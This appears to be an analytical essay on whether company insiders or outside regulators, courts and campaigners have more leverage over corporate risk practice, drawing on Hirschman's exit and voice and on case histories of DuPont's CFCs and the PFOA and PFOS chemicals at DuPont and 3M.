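# Insider and outsider influence on how companies handle technological risk

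## What leverage over a company's risk practices means, and how to tell who had it

Companies that make chemicals, medicines, software or artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide how hard to look for dangers in their products and what to do about those they find. Some of the people who try to influence those decisions work for the company, as scientists, engineers, lawyers or managers. Others work outside it, in government agencies, courtrooms, universities or campaign offices. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, now have a practical reason to ask which group influences these decisions more, and under what conditions. Many of them can choose between a job at a company that builds such systems and a job somewhere else.

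A toxicologist who suspects that a solvent harms the people who handle it could join the manufacturer, the agency that licenses the solvent, a university department that studies it, or a group that campaigns against it. Her best choice depends on what the manufacturer already has in its files, who there can stop a product, and whether a law is coming. She may not know these things before she chooses.

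Here, an insider is anyone the company employs, from a laboratory technician to the chief executive. An outsider is someone who tries to change the company's risk practice from a regulator, court, university, nonprofit, newsroom or another company. Risk practice is what the company does to find, reduce, disclose or refuse a risk, which can differ a good deal from what it announces. Leverage is the difference one person or group makes to that practice, compared with what would have happened without them.

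The comparison at the end of that definition matters most. Suppose the toxicologist joins the manufacturer and persuades it to withdraw the solvent two years before a ban would have forced it to. Her leverage is only those two years, since the solvent would have been withdrawn anyway. If the company would otherwise have hired someone equally stubborn, her leverage is even smaller. If customers buy the same solvent from a competitor, she has changed one company's practice but barely reduced the danger.

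### What each position offers

An insider sees test results early, sometimes while the design can still change. Her colleagues know her and may trust her, and she can propose changes in a meeting that an outsider would have to sue to get. But she depends on the company for her salary and for the data. Outsiders can publish what they find. Injured people can sue for damages, newspapers can embarrass a firm, and gatekeepers, the bodies that must approve a product before anyone can sell or use it, can refuse. Drawing on an earlier review by Briscoe and Gupta, Schifeling and Soderstrom (2022) write in *Advancing Reform* that outside activists can challenge a company more aggressively, while inside activists know better how to get things done there but rely mostly on persuasion because they depend on the organisation.

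Officials can often influence companies without passing a rule, by warning that one will follow. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argues that regulators can best justify such warnings when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, and that the warnings are much harder to defend in a settled industry.

Some people have a bridging role, which combines a job inside a company with a recognised part in an outside body, or the reverse. Schifeling and Soderstrom studied one version, the Climate Corps of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American nonprofit. The fund placed graduate students inside companies, public bodies and other hosts to work on energy projects, and gave them technical and tactical advice. Between 2008 and 2016 the programme ran more than 760 projects at 394 organisations. The fund's help mattered most at hosts that had done very little about climate change and at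 those that had done a lot. The first group lacked the expertise to act. The second had it, but their settled routines left a newcomer little room for fresh ideas. However, all the hosts had asked to take part, and a company would probably be more welcoming to a student who offers to cut its energy bill than to one who thinks its main product is dangerous.

### Voice and exit

The usual terms for the insider's choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) dealt with customers and citizens as much as with employees. People who dislike what an organisation is doing can object from within (voice) or leave (exit). The journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) traces the book to an observation about the Nigerian railways. Their poor service provoked no clamour for reform because the unhappiest freight customers, who were the most likely to make trouble, had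 moved their goods to private truckers. Lowenstein sees the same effect in the United States, where Federal Express took over the post office's most urgent deliveries, and in Cuba, where the government reduced the potential for unrest by letting some people emigrate.

Similarly, if the scientists in a laboratory who worry most about a product can easily find other work, they may leave first, and managers then decide the product's future with people who worry less.

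Yet Hirschman thought the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because a complaint carries more weight when the listener believes the complainer may leave. Managers who fear losing a chemist they cannot replace have a reason to listen to her. That reason disappears once she resigns, unless colleagues might follow her or she takes what she knows to the public. She also has little influence of this kind if managers don't know she might leave. Loyalty, the third term in the title, keeps people at the company long enough to try voice.

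In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty held people back, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. That comparison favored exit. He later thought he had underrated voice, in part because people can benefit from the effort of speaking up itself. Either way, an employee faces a different choice from a railway customer. If she resigns, she can lose her income and all further access to the evidence. If she stays and objects, she can lose a promotion. A whistleblower, an insider who takes information about wrongdoing or danger to someone outside the normal chain of command, may be forced out of the company for speaking up.

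### Five steps from hazard to safer practice

Reducing a risk can take five steps, and a person can influence any of them. Someone has to find the hazard, others have to believe the finding, someone with authority has to decide to act, and staff have to carry out the decision. For the danger to shrink across an industry, other firms also have to follow. The same person can have a lot of influence over one step and none over the next.

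Insiders may not report the hazards they find, even though they hold the test results and so ought to be best at finding them. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), a study of why improvement programmes fail, found that fear of retribution led engineers in every organisation it examined to routinely keep serious design problems from the managers who could have acted on them. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because each hid known defects in the hope that somebody else's would come out first.

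Whether people believe a warning depends partly on who hears it. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Ninova-Solovykh, Wahl and Einwiller (2025) asked American adults to read about a protest over climate policy outside the headquarters of an invented retailer. The protesters were either employees or activists, and their language was either peaceful or aggressive. The 279 people in the final sample saw employees as more legitimate than activists, and activists who used aggressive language as the least legitimate. People who saw the protesters as legitimate also thought worse of the retailer and were more willing to criticise it to others. This suggests that an employee who goes public starts with an advantage over a campaigner. It is weaker evidence about boardrooms, where a director may dismiss a worried employee as a chronic worrier but take a regulator's laboratory seriously.

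Belief does not guarantee a decision either. At a refinery in Lima, Ohio, which BP then owned, members of one team had known for eight years that the plant was burning off butane, and they had known how to stop it. When they did the work, it took two weeks and cost $5,000. It saved $1.5 million a year and reduced pollution. Repenning and Sterman blame the delay on the staff's belief that they had no time or money for improvements and could never make a difference. A company may also fail to act because nobody has a remedy to propose, and outsiders can suggest one. Schifeling and Soderstrom cite research by Buchter on outside groups that gave employees specific workplace practices to propose in support of LGBTQ colleagues. Even a refusal was useful, because the employees could contrast it with the company's professed support for equality.

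After executives decide, the outcome depends on people with deadlines. One company that Repenning and Sterman studied spent millions on a new development process with formal reviews at each stage. Its engineers had to do the extra work by the same delivery dates, so they took shortcuts while appearing to follow the process. An outsider reading the company's procedures would have concluded that its practice had changed, but the engineers knew it had not. A regulator with the right to inspect might have caught some of the shortcuts.

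Most insiders can't require other companies to adopt a practice, whereas a law binds every seller at once. Insiders can sometimes spread a practice by leaving. Winston Ledet, a manager who led a reform of maintenance at the chemical company DuPont, took early retirement and carried the method to other firms, including the Lima refinery. Companies also have their own motives for getting competitors to adopt a practice. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* reports experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. An industry that hopes to avoid stricter regulation therefore has reason to spread a safer practice but keep it modest.

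### Why credit is hard to assign

When an engineer designs out a hazard in the first month of a project, the hazard causes no injuries or lawsuits and often leaves no memo. Repenning and Sterman took the title of their paper, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They argue that most organisations reward people who rescue troubled projects at the last minute over those who prevent the trouble, and that the rescuers rise to senior posts and promote others like themselves. Historians have the same difficulty as managers in recognising prevention, because only the rescues are visible to them.

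Litigation makes the record more lopsided. Plaintiffs can compel a company to hand over files that can show in detail what its scientists knew. But people sue when something has gone wrong, so the files that become public contain many more insiders whose warnings failed to change the company's decision than insiders whose warnings succeeded. Counting only the well-documented cases will probably make insiders seem less influential than they are. Outsiders' failures, such as a petition nobody read or an inspector who missed a problem, are also overlooked, though campaigners and academics tend to publish.

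Companies' own accounts err in the opposite direction, because firms like to describe as voluntary what they did under threat. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) examines seventeen toxic chemicals whose releases in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation covered them at the time. It explains the fall with a three-stage game in which companies choose how much pollution to cut, consumers see the cut and decide whether lobbying for stricter rules is worth the cost, and companies then produce and sell. If consumers find it very hard to organise, companies face no threat and have no reason to cut. If consumers find it very easy, no cut that a company can afford will stop them from lobbying. Between these extremes, companies cut just enough to make lobbying not worthwhile. The paper quotes an official of the home appliance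 makers' association as saying that an industry has to "move faster than the government" if it wants to escape regulation.

The figures for individual states fit this account. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after the economists allowed for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join. But membership is only a rough measure of the threat. The federal government also began requiring public disclosure of toxic releases in 1987, so companies faced the fear of new rules and public embarrassment at the same time, and the totals don't show how much each mattered.

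*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) describes officials who change companies' behaviour by warning, often in private, of rules that they never have to adopt. A historian who finds neither a rule nor a public threat may credit a company's safety staff with a change that began with a phone call from a ministry. The staff may still deserve some of the credit, since an outside threat can give them the argument they need to persuade their colleagues.

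When insiders and outsiders both push for a change, their leverage does not divide neatly into shares. Suppose a company will recall a product only if its chief scientist asks for a recall and a regulator threatens to order one. Removing either person would prevent the recall, so each has full leverage over it. If instead either one would have been enough, then by the definition above neither has any leverage, although together they have all of it. Campaigners sometimes combine inside and outside pressure on purpose. *How Activists Collaboratively Divide the Labor of Making Change* (Buchter and Lobbedez, 2025) describes LGBT rights organisations that took different roles, inside and outside, persuasive and disruptive, toward a common aim. For someone choosing a job, how much one more person would add to either side matters more than how much each side contributed to the last victory.

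### Evidence that helps

Dated internal documents can show who knew of a hazard, who asked for action and who refused it. They are better at proving knowledge than ignorance, because in a firm where people hide problems, the lack of a memo is weak evidence that nobody knew.

The order of events can rule out some explanations. If a company changed its practice before anyone outside knew of the hazard, outsiders who campaigned on that hazard almost certainly did not cause the change. A change that came before a law may still have been a response to it, because companies act on laws they expect. The relevant date is when the threat of the law became credible, which may be years before the law took effect.

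A company that behaved differently in two cases, as DuPont did with two families of fluorine chemicals, makes an even better comparison. Much about the company stays the same, so an observer can focus on what differed, such as the outside pressure or the price of a substitute. Plants within one company allow a similar comparison. Repenning and Sterman report that direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the DuPont plants that had adopted Ledet's maintenance programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants without it. Pump reliability improved by 12% for each doubling of operating experience at the adopting plants, against 5% elsewhere. This is unusually good evidence of leverage from inside, because the second group gives some idea of how the first would have done without Ledet and his team. However, managers who took up the programme may have run better plants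 to begin with, which may explain part of the gap. The gains were also vulnerable to decisions made higher up. Company-wide cost cutting later reduced the workforce and limited the team's ability to expand the programme.

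## DuPont and CFCs: company scientists and the ozone treaty

DuPont sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), one of its two families of fluorine chemicals, under the name Freon. They were cheap and nontoxic, and manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel hairspray, blow insulating foam and clean metal parts for electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe's study of how the company dealt with CFC regulation.

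The warning about CFCs came from outside the industry. The British scientist James Lovelock had built an instrument that could measure traces of CFCs in the air, and he worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. He assumed they were harmless. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break apart there, releasing chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. It is a catalyst, so the reaction does not use it up, and a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. Ozone in the stratosphere shields the ground from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

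DuPont had already invited other manufacturers in 1972 to discuss where CFCs went after their release, and 19 companies then set up a joint fund that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Anyone with the right instruments could also study the atmosphere without DuPont's permission. The company therefore never controlled the evidence on CFCs the way it controlled much of the early health data on PFOA, another of its fluorine chemicals.

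### A pledge and a decade of resistance

In June 1975 DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some of its products harmed health by depleting ozone. The wording is as quoted in *Du Pont*, a paper hostile to the company. The pledge left DuPont to judge when the evidence had become reputable. Meanwhile the company asked Congress and federal agencies to wait two or three years for more research, and a spokesman warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

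Consumers and state governments acted before the federal government did. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, New York required labels on the cans, and legislators introduced bills in a dozen states. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFC propellants. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978, almost every American company had switched, according to Andersen and colleagues. Most of Europe kept using CFCs in spray cans.

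That early defeat changed DuPont's commercial position. American producers now had more factories than they needed, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market, while European rivals such as ICI and Atochem kept their aerosol customers. DuPont had learned that a rule binding only one country's producers puts them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals.

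In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the restrictions to refrigeration and other uses. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. Some evidence also supported the manufacturers. In the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), an industry panel told the United Nations Environment Programme that ozone readings had risen slightly during the 1970s. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from above 10% to between 2% and 4%. The new Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate.

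DuPont spent some $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its chemists identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". In an oral history for the Science History Institute, Heckert recalled that the company had worked on alternatives throughout the dispute, but this is hard to reconcile with Falkner's report that DuPont had to revive the programme in 1986.

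### June 1986: a limit on growth

In its 1980 proposal, the EPA formally found that CFCs endangered the public, which obliged it to act under the Clean Air Act even after a new administration took office. When it did nothing, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued. In a settlement, the EPA agreed to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986. David Doniger, an NRDC lawyer who worked on the issue, explains in NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* that this deadline gave the Reagan administration a reason to want a treaty, because a rule that applied only in the United States would have put American companies at a disadvantage. Doniger has an interest in crediting the lawsuit, but his reasoning fits what had happened with aerosols.

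In May 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. No one had predicted so large or fast a loss, and its cause was still unproven. Newspapers and the public still reacted much more strongly to the idea of a hole in the sky than they had to forecasts of gradual decline. By the spring of 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts in CFC production, and EPA officials were saying that only an 85% reduction would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

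That June, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland reviewed the science for DuPont. Steed was a chemical physicist and the environmental manager of the company's Freon division. McFarland was an atmospheric scientist who had studied ozone at the federal National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration before joining DuPont in 1983, as he told a House committee in his *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007). They started from the industry's production figures. Sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales, and DuPont expected growth of several per cent a year to continue indefinitely. Steed and McFarland put growing production into atmospheric models, with assumptions similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization. Almost every scenario ended in a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that production should not increase,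 and senior management agreed.

Growth in CFC production mattered to DuPont's case for delay. The company had reasoned that scientists could take their time because world production had stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. In a September 1986 position statement signed by Joseph Glas, director of the Freon division, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard at current emissions. But it acknowledged that all the models now predicted significant ozone depletion if emissions rose to three to five times their current level, and that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It therefore supported a worldwide limit under a United Nations treaty.

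Glas also wrote that, with the right incentives, producers could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years, which outsiders could not easily have established for themselves. He said neither the market nor regulation had supplied those incentives. Falkner notes that governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on the chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. Once the industry had conceded that five years might be enough, the EPA and environmental groups could press for a complete phase-out within ten years, rather than the 20 to 30 DuPont wanted.

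The rest of the industry resisted for longer. Doniger recalls that chemical companies found an ally in Donald Hodel, a member of President Reagan's cabinet, who favoured "personal protection" over a treaty. NRDC told reporters that this meant hats and sunglasses, and Doniger says the industry's resistance subsided after the story came out. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. According to a Clinton White House summary, it required countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and cut it by 50% by 1998. DuPont supported the treaty, which it preferred to a faster phase-out under American law alone.

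### March 1988: from a limit to a phase-out

Within weeks of the treaty's signing, an expedition to Antarctica found that chlorine chemicals were the main cause of the ozone hole, and a scientific conference confirmed the finding in November. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert, by then chairman, refused on 4 March. He repeated the 1975 pledge, but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

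In October 1986 NASA and several partner agencies formed the Ozone Trends Panel to re-examine decades of measurements from satellites and ground stations. The panel involved more than 100 scientists, and McFarland was its only member from industry. It released its executive summary on 15 March 1988 (NASA, *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988*, 1988). The panel found that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. DuPont could therefore no longer defend its position as it had eighteen months earlier, by pointing out that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years.

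McFarland and Steed told the director of the Freon division that the company should curtail production, because the stratosphere would recover only if CFC production nearly stopped. Maxwell and Briscoe write that senior management accepted the recommendation and announced a phase-out in less than a week. Heckert remembered the company deciding within three days of receiving the study. DuPont's policy statement is dated 24 March, nine days after the panel's release and 20 days after the letter to the senators.

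McFarland worked at DuPont and sat on the panel that would settle the factual question, so he could vouch for its methods to managers who had spent years distrusting outside forecasts. Yet the chairman refused the senators only eleven days before the panel reported, and DuPont changed its policy only after the findings were public. Maxwell and Briscoe do not say what McFarland had told his managers before the refusal. He may have kept the panel's deliberations to himself, in which case his seat gave DuPont no early warning. If he did warn them, the warning wasn't enough to change the policy sooner.

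The scientists also had an ally in Malloy, the vice-president for external affairs, though his reasons were different. He argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit. DuPont got plenty of credit, although its announcement came with no timetable, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* pointed out the following month.

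### Did DuPont follow the science?

DuPont's officials have consistently said that the company acted when the evidence became firm. McFarland told Congress in 2007 that the phase-out was based on the Trends Panel's report and DuPont's own evaluation of it. Another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The speed of the reversal and the explicit reasoning about growth in 1986 both support this account.

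Scientific evidence explains DuPont's actions at other dates less well. DuPont endorsed a global limit in 1986, when it still considered the uncertainties large and the hazard remote, and before the evidence met the standard it had set in 1975. Scientists tied chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole in the autumn of 1987, but DuPont's chairman was still resisting drastic cuts five months later. European producers had access to the same published research, yet Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The research alone therefore can't explain what DuPont did.

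Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's support for a treaty by the market for substitutes. DuPont made little money on the two most common CFCs and had to give large customers heavy discounts. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They were difficult to make, so only a few big companies could compete, and DuPont had a head start from its research in the 1970s. But no customer would pay the higher price while CFCs were on sale. Governments could create the market by restricting CFCs, and a treaty would do so without shifting sales to European producers. Even a freeze would move customers toward substitutes, because manufacturers with growing sales would not stay with a chemical that might run short. Most of them could also afford the substitutes, since the coolant made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Glas himself spoke of "a tremendous market potential"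 once regulation removed most CFCs.

Some of the numbers are uncertain. A team of experts assembled by the EPA in 1987 estimated that the substitutes would cost only three to five times as much as CFCs to produce. This is a production cost rather than a selling price, so both estimates could be right. If they are, the difference between price and cost would have attracted producers.

The commercial motive does not fully explain DuPont's support for a treaty. Substitutes were already much more expensive than CFCs in 1980, and at that time the high price was a reason to abandon them. DuPont fought the EPA's proposal that year and then gave up its research. By 1986, governments had become more likely to act, and to act together. The commercial motive explains well why DuPont favoured a treaty once regulation looked likely, but the prospect of regulation had much more to do with NRDC's lawsuit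 and the Antarctic ozone hole. Nor can the refrigerant market explain DuPont's shift between 4 and 24 March 1988, because the market did not change in those weeks. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers knew the panel's findings would bring stricter rules sooner and wanted to warn customers to hurry. On that reading, the science influenced DuPont partly because it was expected to lead to new laws. They conclude that the treaty needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together.

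The new market only partly met DuPont's hopes. Electronics companies, which had bought DuPont's most profitable remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only 15% of the applications that had used ozone-depleting substances had moved to other fluorine chemicals. This doesn't refute Maxwell and Briscoe, because managers in 1986 acted on what they expected to earn.

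The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) offers a third explanation in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, drawing on official files and more than 35 interviews. He credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries who agreed about the danger and pressed for regulation. They gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Most important, in his view, they influenced the United States and DuPont, and this changed the conditions under which every other government and company had to decide.

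McFarland's career fits this account closely. He came to DuPont from a government laboratory, worked with assumptions like those of an international scientific assessment, and sat on a panel that NASA had organised. Haas explains better than the others how outside research reached DuPont's managers in a form they trusted, but he explains the timing less well. McFarland joined DuPont in 1983, and the company's policy did not change for three years. It changed after the ozone hole was discovered, production began to grow again and the EPA's deadline drew near. The network supplied the analysis, but something else had to prompt managers to ask for it.

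### What Steed and McFarland added

Maxwell and Briscoe regard the 1988 announcement as speeding up a course that DuPont had chosen two years earlier. Mike Harris, a manager at ICI, reacted similarly at the time, saying that CFCs of this type were clearly going to disappear eventually. If they are right, the scientists could only affect how soon DuPont acted in March 1988. DuPont committed itself a little over two years before governments agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. The scientists therefore brought the commitment forward by at most about two years, and probably less, because the Trends Panel's report would have put pressure on DuPont whoever worked there, and Malloy was already worried that a competitor would move first.

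DuPont's commitment was also loose. In January 1990 the company testified that moving the phase-out up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a website that collects such warnings. In October 1991, after UN bodies reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont adopted 1996 as its own phase-out date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). Still, the 1988 announcement persuaded others that a phase-out was possible. The head of the EPA welcomed it as a signal that substitutes could soon be available, and Maxwell and Briscoe consider the industry's position critical to the London agreement.

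Steed and McFarland probably had more leverage in 1986. They could show managers that DuPont's own sales forecasts led to the result outsiders had been warning about. Their modelling added little to what atmospheric scientists already knew, and the freeze they proposed was far milder than the 85% cut that EPA officials were discussing. Without Steed and McFarland, DuPont would have faced the same lawsuit, ozone hole and deadline, but it could have fought to the end, as Atochem did. Falkner credits DuPont's change of position with breaking the industry's united front. Without that change, the Montreal Protocol might have come later or been weaker, though nobody can say by how much.

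DuPont's scientists also had receptive superiors. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought that fighting every environmental law was bad for business. Under him, DuPont helped Congress and the EPA draft a law on testing new chemicals, and broke with the rest of the industry to support a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. DuPont still resisted restrictions on CFCs in the 1970s, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that Shapiro's attitude survived in the external affairs department, whose staff knew regulators well and could help turn a scientific recommendation into a negotiating position.

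The phase-out lasted because governments soon made it compulsory. President George Bush moved the American deadline to the end of 1995, and by 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the substances the treaty controlled. DuPont's 1975 promise had depended on its managers' view of the evidence. The treaty and the laws implementing it would have prevented a later chairman from simply going back to making CFCs if he doubted the science or was disappointed by the sales of substitutes.

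## DuPont, 3M and PFAS: what company scientists knew and what outsiders forced

While DuPont's managers argued over CFCs, they were also running a factory that depended on another fluorine chemical, perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which DuPont's staff called C8. PFOA stabilizes the reaction that produces Teflon. From 1951 DuPont bought it from 3M, another large American manufacturer, and used it at the Washington Works, a plant in West Virginia near the Ohio border. 3M's own firefighting foam contained a closely related chemical, perfluorooctanesulfonic acid (PFOS), and its stain repellent Scotchgard and food-packaging coating Scotchban contained chemicals that break down into PFOS.

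Both belong to the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a family of some 12,000 compounds built from carbon and fluorine. The very strong bond between those two elements lets the chemicals withstand heat, which made them useful in factories, but it also keeps them from breaking down in soil, rivers or the human body. Auer (2000), then a senior EPA official, estimated in the email *Phaseout of PFOS* that the body takes about four years to get rid of half its PFOS. Anyone who takes in a little every day therefore accumulates it.

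### What DuPont's scientists found

In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported that chemicals used to disperse Teflon enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses. She recommended handling the chemicals "with extreme care". By 1970 the company's scientists had classed PFOA as highly toxic when inhaled. In 1979 its laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a PFOA salt, and both died two days later.

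The findings on people were less clear, and DuPont took advantage of the uncertainty. In 1978 its occupational physician noticed that an unusually large share of employees who worked near Teflon had high liver-enzyme readings. DuPont had two laboratories run the tests, and they agreed on the trend but defined a normal reading differently. The physician and the company adopted the more permissive definition and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

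In 1981, 3M told DuPont that the fetuses of rats exposed to PFOA during pregnancy had eye defects. DuPont began monitoring seven pregnant employees, and two of their babies had eye or nostril defects. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, but DuPont had treated a rate of one in five as alarming in its monitoring guidelines. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit. It told the authorities nothing and told employees that it knew of no birth defects caused by C8 (PFOA) at DuPont.

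In 1984, DuPont sent employees to collect tap water from their homes and from public places around the plant. Some of the samples contained PFOA.

### The decision of 1984

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from thousands of internal documents that plaintiffs later obtained in lawsuits. DuPont's medical director alerted the heads of the business units, and on 22 May they met at headquarters with the chief toxicologist and members of the legal and scientific staff. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to cut emissions, or keep using it and do nothing about emissions. The executives chose to do nothing about emissions, although they understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using PFOA. DuPont then more than doubled production.

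DuPont's managers thought that replacing PFOA would endanger profits of $100 million to $200 million a year, which Shapira and Zingales value at a total of about $1.1 billion in 1984 money. Cutting emissions would have cost far less. According to a memo on the meeting, an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. At an interest rate of 5.6% after inflation, paying $1 million a year forever is equivalent to paying nearly $18 million at once. Including construction, Shapira and Zingales put the total cost at $18.8 million. They put the harm to the plant's neighbours at $369 million or more, so the incinerator was clearly worth building for the community as a whole.

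DuPont's shareholders, however, would bear only the penalties, and only if somebody caught the company. Shapira and Zingales assume that the managers foresaw exactly what DuPont would eventually pay. In 2005 it settled a lawsuit over drinking water for a reported $107 million, plus a health study and medical monitoring valued at around $350 million, and paid $16.5 million to settle with the EPA. In 2017 it paid $670.7 million to people who had fallen ill. Discounted at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, the 2005 payments were worth about $66 million at the time of the meeting and the 2017 payment only about $31 million. Together they come to roughly $100 million. The incinerator was therefore a good investment for shareholders only if

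probability of getting caught × $100 million > $18.8 million,

which means a probability above about 19%. If the managers put the chance at one in ten, the expected penalty was $10 million and the incinerator cost almost twice as much. A higher interest rate strengthens the result. At 13.5%, the rate on ten-year government debt on the day of the meeting, the threshold rises to about 27%, because the distant penalties shrink faster than the cost of the incinerator.

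No document gives the managers' estimate of the probability of getting caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont's eventual punishment required four unlikely events: a corporate defence lawyer took the neighbours' case, DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails, West Virginia's highest court adopted a helpful new doctrine, and the plaintiffs spent their settlement on research. Four independent events with even odds would all happen only 6.25% of the time. But this calculation covers only one of the ways DuPont could have been caught. By May 2000 the EPA was asking PFOA producers for information, after 3M had reported its findings on PFOS. The candid emails also did more to increase the penalty than to expose the pollution.

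Weak enforcement at the time is better evidence. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for risks they had failed to report. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. A manager in 1984 would have had good reason to expect never to hear from the EPA about PFOA.

The executives may also have received a weakened version of the evidence. The memo recorded a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", and left out important findings. Still, better toxicology alone would not have changed the calculation, because harm to the neighbours counted only to the extent that outsiders might discover it and make DuPont pay. The expected delay before payment mattered as much as the probability of having to pay. If DuPont had expected to pay the same sums by 1990, the incinerator would have been worth building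 at any probability above about 3%. A scientist inside the company could hardly make the threat of payment credible without going to a regulator, a court or a newspaper.

The same incentives discouraged DuPont from learning more. In 1988 it learned that PFOA caused cancer in animals. Three years later its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". When tests near the plant found PFOA above DuPont's own community limit of one part per billion, the company raised the limit to 150. In 1994 it numbered the copies of a memo on PFOA's effects and had recipients return them for shredding.

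### Kris Hansen and 3M's withdrawal

3M had known about PFOS for almost as long. In the late 1970s its scientists found that fairly low daily doses killed monkeys within weeks. Around the same time, two academic researchers, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, found a fluorine compound in human blood and asked 3M whether Scotchgard might be the source. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) reports that a 3M chemist, Richard Newmark, later told a colleague that his lab had identified the compound as PFOS and that company lawyers had urged the lab not to admit it. Guy had no funding to pursue the question and eventually became a dentist.

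Kris Hansen had been at 3M for about a year when her manager, Jim Johnson, asked her in 1997 to find out whether an outside laboratory had made a mistake. The laboratory had compared the blood of 3M factory workers with Red Cross blood, which seemed to contain PFOS too. Hansen found PFOS in every sample she could buy. Her superiors suggested that her equipment was dirty, then bought three more of the machines she used and had her repeat the tests at the manufacturer's site. She ruled out a fault in her method when she finally found clean samples among blood from rural China, where few people used 3M's products, and in blood collected before 3M made PFOS.

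In early 1999 Hansen presented her results to 3M's chief executive and other senior managers. She recalls that they asked who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed, and that the chief executive appeared to fall asleep. Soon afterwards her manager restricted her to tests a supervisor had requested and gave the PFOS research to someone else.

Johnson already knew the answer to the question he had given Hansen. He told ProPublica that he had found PFOS in blood from the general public in the 1970s and had tried over the years to persuade several executives to stop making it. After two decades without success, he hired the outside laboratory knowing that it would also test ordinary blood, and so arranged for the company to produce evidence that it would find hard to ignore. "It was time," he said. He then took early retirement and left Hansen to defend the results.

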